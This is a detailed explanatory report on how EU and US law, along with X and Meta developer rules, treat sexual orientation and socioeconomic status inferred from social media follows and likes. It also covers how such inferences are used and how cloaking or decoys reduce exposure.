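A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests. The country's Chief Ethics Commission published most of each declaration online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

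Data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation are special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The article covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The Court rejected this narrower interpretation because it would not fit the rest of the GDPR, which defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" information about it, and because it would weaken the protection that Article 9 is meant to provide.

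But a partner's name is much stronger evidence than a follow. Liking "Britney Spears" was one of the clues in the 2013 Facebook study, but it only slightly changed the odds that a man was gay. The Court did not say how probable it must be that a deduction is correct.

In a later case, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines that need no prescription were health data, even though customers might be buying for somebody else. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes from the case law that neither the probability nor the accuracy of a deduction matters.

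If probability never mattered, nearly every follow list would be special category data, since a model could infer something about the user's ethnicity or politics from it. Whether the Court would accept that result is uncertain. The orientation score is a clearer case of special category data than the follows, because the company calculates it to estimate a protected trait.

### False information can be sensitive too

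The Court has largely ruled out the defence that the company's orientation score is too inaccurate to reveal anything. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information.

In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court applied the principle to false information, holding that it was still sensitive data. In 2018 someone had anonymously posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

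Under these rulings, a model's label of "gay" would be special category data even if the man is heterosexual, as most of the flagged men in the earlier example were. *Russmedia* was about a false statement, not a statistical estimate, but it and the 2023 ruling make it hard to argue that a score falls outside Article 9 because the model is inaccurate.

The ruling also gave marketplace operators new duties, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* sets out. Before publishing an advertisement, an operator must check whether it contains sensitive data and whether the advertiser is the person the data are about. If the data are about someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. Operators must also take measures to prevent such advertisements from being copied to other sites.

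Fritz and Pfleger think this reasoning could extend to any platform that earns money by spreading users' content. If they are right, a platform could be responsible for a post listing supposedly gay users. A list of supposedly poor users would not trigger the same checks, although the GDPR's general rules would still apply.

### When a like makes data public

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". This exception looks like the company's best defence, since anyone can see who an ordinary X account follows.

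The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the exception narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority had objected to how Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, partly through embedded Like buttons, and linked it to their accounts. The Court held that people do not make a visit public just by visiting a site.

A click on a Like button counts as public only if the user had already explicitly chosen, through settings they understood, to show it to an unlimited number of people. If the site has no such settings, the user must have explicitly agreed to that visibility after the site clearly explained who could see the click.

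Likes on X do not meet this test because the general public can no longer see them. Facebook page likes are public by default, but a user who leaves that setting unchanged has hardly made an explicit choice.

Follows on X are harder to judge. Users can hide them only by protecting the whole account, so the company could argue that anyone who knows this and keeps a public account has chosen to show their follows. But many users may never have thought about it, and the Court left it to national courts to decide whether users had a real choice.

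Even if Dana made her follows public, she did not publish the company's conclusion about her sexual orientation. The exception covers only data that people make public about themselves, so it probably does not cover an estimate that someone else derives from those data.

The same ruling could make the SES score harder to justify. If a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items when it collects them, Article 9 applies to the whole set if it contains at least one sensitive item. A full follow list might include a church, a political party or a diabetes support group, so a company that downloads the list only to estimate income might still need an Article 9 exception. It could reduce this risk by collecting only follows of selected shops and restaurants.

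### Limits on advertising

The Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems accepted Facebook's new terms in 2018 and then regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people, according to SCL's *Court of Justice of the European Union rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). The advertisements were based on an analysis of his interests rather than directly on his sexual orientation. He had also mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion, which raised the question of whether this allowed Meta to use other data about it.

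In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that even if Schrems had made his sexual orientation public at an event, this did not allow Meta to collect and analyse other data about it, including data from other websites and apps, to personalise advertisements. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* adds that the GDPR's general principles still limit how companies use data that people have made public.

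The other half of the ruling protects Dana against both scores. Under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, organisations may use only the data they need for a purpose. The Court held that a social network may not use, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it holds without any limit on time or type. This applies to an old like for a discount store as much as to a like for a gay magazine. But the Court did not set a maximum period, so companies and regulators can still disagree about how old the data may be.

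The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Baker McKenzie notes that this ban has no exemptions. Even if Dana explicitly consented to the orientation score under the GDPR, X could not use it to choose her advertisements.

The ban does not cover SES. A platform could show advertisements for payday loans to people with low SES scores if it complied with the GDPR and other laws, such as those on consumer credit. Children have broader protection, because platforms may not show any advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

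The ban has already affected a feature similar to follows. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by the groups they had joined. Campaigners had complained that membership of these groups could reveal special category data, and the European Commission had asked LinkedIn for information.

### Exploiting a person's economic situation

The EU's *AI Act* is unusual in protecting people because of their economic position. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

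Neither estimating Dana's SES nor showing her discount vouchers meets these conditions. A system that found people in financial trouble and pressured them into ruinous loans might meet them. In cases between these, it will often be hard to prove that the AI distorted someone's behaviour, because people in financial trouble also take out bad loans when no AI is involved.

The Act also bans some forms of *social scoring*, in which an AI system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred ones. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A landlord who rejected tenants because of the television shows they follow might violate the ban. A simple formula might not count as AI, since the Act's definition does not cover every statistical calculation.

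The EU AI Act bans systems that infer a person's sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion or political opinions from biometric data, such as images of faces. Follows and likes are not biometric data, so the GDPR is the main law covering a sexual orientation score inferred from them.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its proposed GDPR amendments were not yet law in early December 2026, so the rules and rulings described here still apply.

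EU member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to reach an agreement with the European Parliament, where a split in the largest group, the centre-right EPP, had at one point paused the talks (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). On 19 November, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

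The Commission's proposal would have affected inferred traits mainly by changing the definition of personal data. Information would have counted as personal only if the organisation holding it could identify the person. A company that held income scores under random codes, with no realistic way to find out whose they were, could have treated the scores as outside the GDPR even if another company could link the codes to names.

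The governments have rejected this change. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a February 2026 draft had already removed it. By June, a compromise text had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the October position also keeps the existing definition but adds standards for replacing names with codes.

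A leaked draft included an even more important change, which would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait and left many inferences without its protection. The Commission dropped this change from the published proposal but did propose a new exception for sensitive data that remain in the material used to train AI.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of several changes in March but still called for the rejection of the whole package in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). One remaining concern is how people find out what has been inferred about them. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports on the package by the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their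 rights at work, and Dana would need to make the same kind of request to see her scores.

The part of the package that amends the AI Act moved faster. Parliament and the governments reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Parliament has voted in favour by 423 to 57. One provision would allow organisations to process special category data to detect bias in AI systems. This could help fill a gap in research on income estimates, which rarely reports accuracy by ethnic group. But checking whether a score treats ethnic groups fairly requires collecting or estimating people's ethnicity, which Article 9 protects.

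### California and other US states

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. If Dana lives in California, her main protection is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers companies above certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal information they handle. It doesn't cover universities or most small landlords.

The Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. Both of Dana's scores qualify. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to see such inferences, including those a business generates itself and those it draws from public information. Dana could therefore ask to see her scores even though her follows are public, but the business would not have to reveal trade secrets about how it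 calculated them.

The Act treats the two scores differently, much as the GDPR does. Its definition of sensitive personal information includes information that a business collects and analyses about someone's sexual orientation, but not about their income or class. The only financial details it covers are those that give access to an account, such as an account number combined with a password or security code.

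California restricts the use of sensitive information less than the EU does. A business there does not generally need consent to process sensitive information about adults, but people can tell it to limit its use of that information. California's definition of sensitive information also leaves out political opinions, which Article 9 of the GDPR covers.

California's regulations on risk assessments and automated decisions took effect in January 2026. A business must assess the risks before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information or uses automated technology for a significant decision. It must also do so before using automated processing to infer someone's "economic situation" from systematic observation, but only if it observes that person as an employee, contractor, student or applicant. This provision would cover an employer that monitored its staff and estimated their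 finances, but not a retailer that did the same to its customers, though another provision might apply to the retailer.

Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. The business must tell people in advance, explain how the technology works when asked and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Advertising does not count as such a decision, so a business can use an SES score to choose Dana's advertisements without following these rules.

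Most other state privacy laws require consent before a business processes sensitive data. Virginia's definition, which several states have largely copied, covers data "revealing" traits such as ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. It is unclear whether "revealing" includes indirect clues, the same question the European court answered in the OT case. Colorado's rules avoid this ambiguity by explicitly covering *sensitive data inferences*.

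State privacy laws rarely protect economic status. New Jersey's law lists financial information as sensitive, but its examples are account numbers, log-ins and card details. Many state laws also exempt publicly available information, and it is often unclear whether the exemption covers inferences drawn from it.

### When a score decides who gets a loan or a home

Whether US credit-reporting law covers a score depends more on how the score is used than on which trait it describes. The federal *Fair Credit Reporting Act* of 1970 covers information about a person's creditworthiness, character, "personal characteristics" or "mode of living" when a company supplies it for decisions about credit, insurance or employment, or for certain other purposes, including renting a home.

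A company that regularly sells SES scores to landlords for tenant screening would probably count as a *consumer reporting agency*. It would then have to investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. A landlord who rejected an applicant because of her score would have to tell her and name the company that supplied it.

A score based on followed brands would be hard to defend under this standard because it puts a person in the correct half of the income distribution only about 56% of the time. The same duties would apply to an orientation score if the company sold it for tenant screening, and using that score could also break anti-discrimination laws.

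The Act generally does not apply if the landlord looks up Dana's follows and estimates her income himself, because no outside company has supplied a report. It also mostly does not cover ordinary advertising, unless the advertiser uses information that an agency collected for credit reports.

Federal housing and credit laws prohibit discrimination based on traits such as race, religion and sex, and the credit law also protects people whose income comes from public assistance. Neither law prohibits discrimination based only on low income, whether actual or inferred.

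### What X and Meta allow

X's rules for outside developers are stricter about economic status than most privacy laws. Developers may never infer a user's "negative financial status or condition", or store such an inference. The same ban covers health, political beliefs, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation, trade union membership and crime.

Because of the word "negative", the rule bans labelling Dana as poor but does not clearly ban labelling her neighbour as rich. A scale like He and Tsvetkova's gives everyone a score, so a developer could not apply it to individuals without inferring that some of them are badly off. Even if the developer stored only the high scores, everyone else's status would be fairly easy to guess.

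Other X rules cover much of what the list leaves out. X prohibits individual profiling, background checks, and credit or insurance risk analyses. It also restricts matching an account to a person outside X, such as a tenant in a landlord's files. Without the user's explicit consent, a developer may base the match only on public data or information the user supplied directly, and may use it only in ways the user would reasonably expect.

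X makes an exception for aggregate analysis if the developer stores no personal data, including usernames and user IDs. A researcher could therefore publish the average status of a newspaper's followers, but could not keep a file of individual scores with usernames. In another guide, X says only that such analysis "may be allowed for research purposes".

The rules on training models with X data are also inconsistent. One page bans using the data to train "a foundation or frontier model" other than Grok, X's own model, while the other guide bans using it to train machine-learning models in general. A researcher could fit a simple regression to follows under the first rule, but perhaps not under the second.

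All these restrictions apply to developers and not to X itself, so they don't protect Dana from profiling by X, which has the fullest record of her follows. X's privacy policy allows it to make its own inferences about users. There may be a reasonable argument for treating X differently from developers, since users have a relationship with X and can view and change some of its inferences.

Meta's Platform Terms for developers focus more on uses than on inferred traits. They prohibit using Meta's platform data to decide who is eligible for housing, jobs, insurance, credit or similar opportunities. They also prohibit discrimination and surveillance. A developer who estimated a user's income to choose which products to show would not break the eligibility rule, though other terms might apply. X's approach stops some harmful scores from being created, while Meta's can also cover harmful uses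 of unlisted traits.

Meta also infers people's interests for its own advertising. In 2022 it removed many targeting options that referred to sensitive topics, such as health causes, sexual orientation, religious practices and political beliefs. Advertisers can often still reach similar people by choosing less obvious interests that correlate with these traits, just as a model can predict sexual orientation from likes for popular singers.

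### What is known about enforcement

Regulators have punished companies for using sensitive traits, including traits inferred from likes. In November 2024, for example, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta 21.6 billion won (about $15 million) after finding that it had collected information on the religion, political views and same-sex relationships of about 980,000 Facebook users without proper consent. The regulator also found that Meta had analysed the pages people liked and the advertisements they clicked to create advertising categories related to sensitive traits.

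Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It considered use of Grindr alone to be special category data. In 2026, netzpolitik.org reported that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive Grindr data. Using a gay dating app is much stronger evidence of sexual orientation than following a singer, so these cases do not show how regulators would treat a score built from many weak clues.

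There appears to be no comparable case about inferring socioeconomic status (SES) from follows or likes. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its basic principles or Article 9. Regulators could therefore impose large fines for misusing either score, but it would be harder to show that an SES score was unlawful.

In 2012, the US data broker Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Spokeo had combined online and offline information, including data from social networks, into personal profiles and marketed them to employers. The case shows that the Act can cover profiles built partly from social media, although the settlement did not test the accuracy of any particular inference.

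Platforms can act faster than regulators. In 2016 Facebook stopped the British insurer Admiral from using drivers' posts and likes to set car insurance discounts. X can audit developers once a year and suspend or end their access to its data, including for uses that go against people's reasonable expectations of privacy. There is little public information about how often it does this, or whether it has ever penalised a developer for estimating someone's finances.

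Breaches are also hard to detect. A developer can request follow lists for an apparently harmless purpose and calculate the scores on its own computers, where X would not see them. Someone who copies public pages without using the API may never have agreed to the developer rules. Dana could use her right of access to find out about a score, but only if she already suspected which company had it.

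## What inferred traits are used for, and what reduces the exposure

Many uses of inferred traits are plausible, but far fewer are documented, and it is often unclear whether they involve follows or likes at all. This matters to Dana because hiding her three follows won't change the advertisements she sees if advertisers can already buy an estimate of her income from another source.

### Advertising

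Targeted advertising is the best-documented use of inferred traits. Torres (2018), writing for the careers site Ladders, listed income and net worth among Facebook's targeting options. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that Facebook's financial categories came largely from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, so the listing doesn't show that Facebook estimated income from likes. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop offering the brokers' categories.

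In 2016 Facebook also applied for a patent on "socioeconomic group classification based on user features", to help advertisers and other outside companies reach its users. According to SlashGear's *Facebook Wants To Figure Out If You're Middle Class*, the features included education, home ownership, travel history and internet use. In one example, a graduate degree added 15% to a young user's likelihood of being middle class, while a high school diploma added 5%. For a 40-year-old, not owning a home reduced the likelihood. These facts are more direct evidence of status than most likes.

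An earlier Facebook patent describes using what people read, a signal closer to follows. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Patents Inferring Income of Users* suggests that newspaper readers might earn more than people who read only celebrity gossip blogs. Patents and patent applications describe methods a company wants to protect, so neither document shows that Facebook used these methods.

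The best evidence that likes can make advertising more effective comes from a 2017 study of personality targeting by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. They chose Facebook users who liked a page typical of extraverts or of introverts, then showed them beauty advertisements written for one type or the other. People whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery system had influenced who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The true effect could therefore be smaller.

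A correct guess about income is often harmless. Matz and colleagues give the example of a company that sells printers for $30 to $5,000 and wants to show each customer one they can afford. But the same estimate could help a lender find people who are desperate for money.

A US Senate committee reported in 2013 that data brokers sold lists of financially vulnerable people under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It", and warned that such lists would appeal to sellers of high-cost loans. The report did not show that the lists were built from likes or follows. Correct guesses do the most harm when these loans are advertised, because people who are short of money are the most likely to accept them, while wrong guesses mostly waste an advertisement.

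For housing and jobs, the harm comes from not seeing an advertisement. Someone wrongly labelled as poor may never learn about an apartment they could afford, and a correct label can also keep a person out of a better neighbourhood. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) notes that Facebook faced years of criticism over interest categories that led to people of colour being excluded from housing advertisements.

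When Facebook removed sensitive categories in 2022, it dropped "Hispanic culture" but initially kept "Spanish language". Even when an advertiser chooses neutral settings, Facebook's system may show the ad to some groups more than others because it is designed to find people who will respond. Chen and colleagues, who inferred traits from Facebook ads, cite several studies that found such differences in who sees ads.

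### Salary offers

Matz and colleagues discuss how an employer who knew an applicant's current pay could make a lower offer. They cite a 2017 CareerBuilder survey which found that 70% of employers look at applicants' profiles, but there is no good evidence that employers estimate pay from likes.

The estimates would also be too rough to use in a salary negotiation. Matz and colleagues point out that an employer can simply ask applicants what salary they expect.

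If employers did use such estimates, accurate ones would harm people who are already underpaid. An applicant earning $60,000 would probably get a lower offer than an equally qualified one earning $80,000. Women and many minority groups have traditionally earned less for the same work, so basing offers on past pay can perpetuate the gap. Several large American cities passed laws in 2017 that stop hiring managers from asking about salary history, but employers could get around these laws by estimating it. An estimate that is too low would also harm well-paid applicants, but they could correct it by revealing their pay, which wouldn't help someone who really is badly paid.

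Matz and colleagues also suggest that a company could estimate applicants' social background to check whether its hiring software discriminates against poorer people, as long as the hiring manager never sees the estimates. This is reasonable because it relies on group averages, though asking applicants to volunteer their background would give better data.

### Prices, credit and insurance

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published initial findings on *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to set individual prices. They studied documents from companies that supply pricing tools and advice, and found that retailers could use details such as a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts to adjust prices or decide which products to show first.

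These findings are good evidence that the tools exist but weaker evidence of how often people pay more because of them, since the staff relied partly on hypothetical examples. The details the staff highlighted came from browsing and shopping, not from follows or likes.

A store that personalises prices may charge more to people who have few alternatives, as well as to people it identifies as rich. *The Wall Street Journal* found in 2012 that the office supplier Staples varied its online prices, apparently according to how close the shopper was to a rival's store, and that the areas that saw discounts tended to be richer. If poorer shoppers have fewer stores nearby, being identified as poor could raise a person's prices, whether or not the guess is correct.

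Lenders use some digital traces. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) analysed purchases on credit from a German online retailer. Simple facts, such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, predicted defaults about as well as a credit bureau's score (an AUC of roughly 0.70 versus 0.68). These facts did not include follows or likes.

An applicant who is correctly predicted to default may be refused a loan they need, though the refusal may also spare them a debt they couldn't repay. When the prediction is wrong, the lender denies credit to someone who would have repaid it. Neither of them may ever discover the error, because without a loan there is no repayment record to check the prediction against.

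The clearest case involving likes is Admiral's plan for car insurance discounts, which Facebook stopped in 2016. The insurer had intended to search young drivers' posts and likes for signs of traits such as conscientiousness. It said it would only lower prices, never raise them. Even so, careful drivers with unusual tastes or no Facebook account would have paid more than careful drivers whose posts and likes showed those signs.

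Goethals and colleagues mention that health insurers could look for people with unhealthy habits or illnesses and charge them more or refuse to cover them. They cite no insurer that has done this with likes. The practice would harm people who are already ill, and healthy people wrongly identified as ill would also pay more.

### Government screening

In June 2025 the US State Department announced that applicants for student and exchange visas would have to make their social media profiles public so officials could review them. In December it extended the requirement to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas and their families. According to news reports about an internal cable, officers were to look for signs of hostility towards the United States, its institutions or its founding principles.

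Reviewing social media is therefore official practice, but it is unclear how much follows and likes matter. The State Department has not published how many refusals were based on them. Making an Instagram account public lets a visa officer see which accounts it follows, but the officer would not see likes on X unless X or the posts' authors supplied them.

A visa officer who treats a follow or like as a political statement will sometimes be right, and may then deny someone a visa over a lawful opinion. The officer will also deny visas to people who don't hold the opinion, such as a student who follows an extremist movement's leaders in order to write about it. If dangerous applicants are rare, most of the people flagged will be harmless, as with other rare traits.

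Inferring a trait is most dangerous where the trait is a crime. Goethals and colleagues warn that in some countries where homosexuality is illegal, inferring sexual orientation from likes could lead to a death sentence, though they do not report a case. A wrong guess would be almost as dangerous as a correct one.

### Why deleting the obvious likes does little

Deleting the most revealing likes leaves many weak clues, which together can still reveal a trait. Suppose a model initially gives a man even odds of being a Republican. He likes one conservative page that multiplies the odds by 10, and 12 ordinary pages, about things like country music and hunting, that each multiply them by 1.3. If the clues were independent, the odds would be about 233 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. Without the conservative page, they would still be about 23 to 1, or 96%.

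In practice, such likes overlap, so the remaining evidence would be weaker than this. But many people have no obvious likes to delete, including most users labelled gay in the 2013 Facebook study.

People are also bad at recognising which clues matter. In *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022) trained a model to infer Twitter users' opinions on feminism, Hillary Clinton and atheism. They picked the 54 words, follows and mentions that the model relied on most and asked 1,143 American Twitter users which opinion each one indicated. More than half of the participants answered correctly for only 20 of the 54. The share of correct answers was 33% for feminism, 39% for Clinton and 50% for atheism.

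The participants were not representative of Twitter users, and they may never have heard of some of the accounts, which real followers would know better. Still, *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* reports a similar weakness with other material. People were worse than algorithms at disguising an author's gender or the country where photographs were taken.

### Hiding selected likes from a model

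An algorithm could instead tell users which likes to hide. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues tested this idea, which they call *cloaking*, in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), a workshop paper that preceded their 2017 journal article. The platform would ignore a cloaked like when inferring traits, but the user's friends could still see it (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015 working paper).

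The researchers used data on 164,883 American Facebook users and copied the method of the 2013 study. For each of 23 traits, they assumed that an advertiser would target the 10% of users with the highest scores. They then removed each targeted user's likes one at a time, starting with the one that raised the score most, until the user dropped out of the top 10%.

This took an average of 7.5 likes, or usually about 2% to 4% of a person's total. The table shows some of the results. The last column is for *naive Bayes*, a simple model that treats every like as independent evidence:

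| Trait | Likes to hide, all targeted users | Users who had the trait | Users who did not | All targeted users, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 65.4 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
| Average of 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

Cloaking therefore corrects wrong inferences better than it conceals true ones, probably because people who have a trait tend to leave more evidence of it.

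A platform could also make cloaking much harder by choosing another model, such as naive Bayes, which treats each related like as separate evidence. A user who likes 20 similar pages may then have to hide most of them. Naive Bayes was slightly less accurate than the main model, but a company might accept that to discourage cloaking.

These results are compatible with the point that deleting a few likes does little, mainly because cloaking only has to bring a score below a cut-off. In the Republican's example, hiding the conservative page lowers the probability from 99.6% to 96%. That is enough to avoid targeting by an advertiser with a 99% cut-off, but the predicted probability that he is a Republican is still very high. Cloaking also removes the likes with the most weight in the model, which may not be the ones the user thinks are revealing.

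Goethals and colleagues tested how long the protection from cloaking lasts. Using Facebook data on 220,489 Americans, they hid a random half of each person's likes from the model. They then cloaked the users with the top 5% of scores and gradually restored the hidden likes to simulate new ones.

The protection faded quickly. Of the users cloaked against the inference that they were male, 57.6% were still protected after 10% of the new likes had appeared, and 21.5% after all of them had. More than 80% of the people originally targeted as Republicans became targets again. Cloaking against inferences about sexual orientation lasted longer, especially for women.

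A stronger version hides whole groups of related pages, including any that the user likes later. The researchers used an algorithm to sort all the pages into 50 groups. One user was no longer labelled Republican after hiding the pages "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", but the label returned when he liked pages such as "Sarah Palin". Hiding every page in the two relevant groups, which were mainly about right-wing politics and Christianity, kept him below the cut-off. The model could use only 149 of his 175 likes. With this version, 86.6% of the users cloaked as male were still protected at the end.

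Hiding more likes also makes other predictions less accurate, including ones a user might welcome. Goethals and colleagues measured this loss for predictions of personality traits and found it was mostly small. A bigger limitation is that their data had no dates, so they had to assume in their simulation that people's tastes stay the same. If someone's interests change, a hidden trait might stay hidden for longer, or new likes might reveal it.

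Both studies tested cloaking on stored data, not as a working feature of a platform. Cloaking would need the platform's cooperation, and the platform would have to infer a person's sexual orientation before it could tell them which likes to hide. It also wouldn't protect someone whose public likes an outside analyst had already copied.

### Adding decoys

Users can also add misleading clues. Waniek and colleagues compared removing follows with adding them, using Twitter users with known opinions on five topics. Removing the most revealing follows had almost no effect on three of the four types of model tested. Adding follows that suggested the opposite opinion worked much better, and made all but the neural network less accurate than random guessing. The neural network had been the least accurate model to begin with.

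Decoy follows let people keep following the accounts they enjoy, but they don't make a user look neutral. A model that sorts everyone into supporters and opponents will probably put a well-disguised supporter among the opponents, and that user could then suffer the consequences of an opinion they don't hold. Decoys could be especially risky for visa applicants, because an officer may think a decoy follow is sincere. Waniek and colleagues tested their method only on algorithms, so its effect on human readers is unknown.

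Cecconello and colleagues tested decoys on Spotify, using the same data from which they had inferred traits. They picked playlists from other users that would mislead their models and added them to each person's profile. The table shows the F1 scores for some of the ten traits tested:

| Trait | No decoys | One decoy | Four decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Economic status | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
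| Gender | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Average of ten traits | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

One decoy reduced the average F1 score by about 0.10, or roughly a quarter, and further decoys reduced it only slightly more. Blurring or removing some of the data Spotify calculates about songs, such as tempo and mood, had almost no effect.

The results probably overstate how well decoys would protect ordinary users. The researchers chose the decoy playlists with full knowledge of the model they wanted to mislead and of each user's true traits. They also adjusted the numbers describing those playlists to mislead the model further, and a user might not be able to find real songs that match. An analyst with a different model would probably be harder to fool, and one who knew about the decoys could train a new model on profiles that contain them.

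*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from editing written posts and adding a phrase that makes some language models refuse to answer, but a list of follows has no text to edit.

### Hiding likes from the public

A platform can protect all its users by limiting what other people can see, as X did when it hid likes in June 2024. This probably prevents more profiling by strangers than asking each user to choose decoys, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

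The change might also, as a side effect, make people more willing to like controversial posts. Chuai and colleagues tested this with 153,704 posts that 1,045 accounts published from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They compared accounts that people might be embarrassed to be seen liking, such as those of politicians, extremists and OnlyFans creators, with those of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

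Likes for the risky accounts rose by an estimated 1% relative to the others, with a margin of error from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise. Comparing likes with reposts, which were still public, also showed no significant change. These results make a large increase unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

In a separate survey, 203 American X users said they would be slightly more willing to like posts on subjects such as abortion and immigration if their likes were private, with an average increase of three to five points on a 100-point scale. Almost half of them learned from the survey that X had hidden likes, so some users may not have changed their behaviour because they didn't know about the change. However, the main result was the same in a period four months after the change.

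The study measured how people behaved and did not test how well anyone could infer their traits. X still has all the likes and can use them as before, a political party can still see who likes its posts, and Dana's three follows remain visible.

Facebook's advertising settings have a similar limitation. *Performing Platform Governance* describes controls that let users stop advertisers from targeting them by employer, job title, education or relationship status. But Facebook states in small print that this "does not affect whether we can use this same profile information" to put users in other categories or personalise their advertisements. Even after users turn off this targeting, Facebook keeps the information and can still draw conclusions from it.

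### What those who hold the data can do

Users can do little alone, so much depends on the researchers and companies that hold the data. The simplest protection is to avoid making inferences that nobody needs, which *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* calls "data and inference minimization". For example, a store that wants to recommend a printer could ask the customer for a price range instead of estimating their income.

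Researchers who only need to compare groups can publish averages and keep individual scores private, but averages for small groups can still reveal one person's score. Suppose one report gives an average status score of 0.30 for ten employees, and another gives 0.40 for the same group without Dana. The totals are 3.0 and 3.6, so Dana's score must be −0.6. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this if both groups were above it, so researchers also need to check whether readers could work out someone's score by comparing published groups.

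Once researchers have calculated the averages, they can delete the individual scores, or at least the usernames attached to them. Companies can do the same when an advertising campaign ends. This prevents old estimates from being used after someone has changed jobs or started earning more, and it leaves less data for a hacker or a new owner to misuse. But someone harmed by a score may need a record of it to complain, so a company that uses scores for important decisions should keep them only long enough to allow a challenge.

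Anyone who passes on an estimate should include its error rate in a form the recipient can understand. "Low income" sounds like a fact, while "59% likely to earn less than the median" shows how weak the evidence is. For a rare trait, the most useful figure is the share of flagged people who actually have it. The recipient also needs to know when the data were collected and whether anyone tested the model on people similar to the person being assessed.

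Finally, companies can show people what they have inferred and let them correct it. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes research that used controlled advertising campaigns to test Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button and found that its explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. A useful explanation would name the inferred trait and the follows or likes that contributed most to it, which is information that cloaking also requires.

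People should be able to correct an inferred trait without revealing more than they want to. For example, a company that has labelled someone as poor could let them delete the label and block any new one without asking what they earn.
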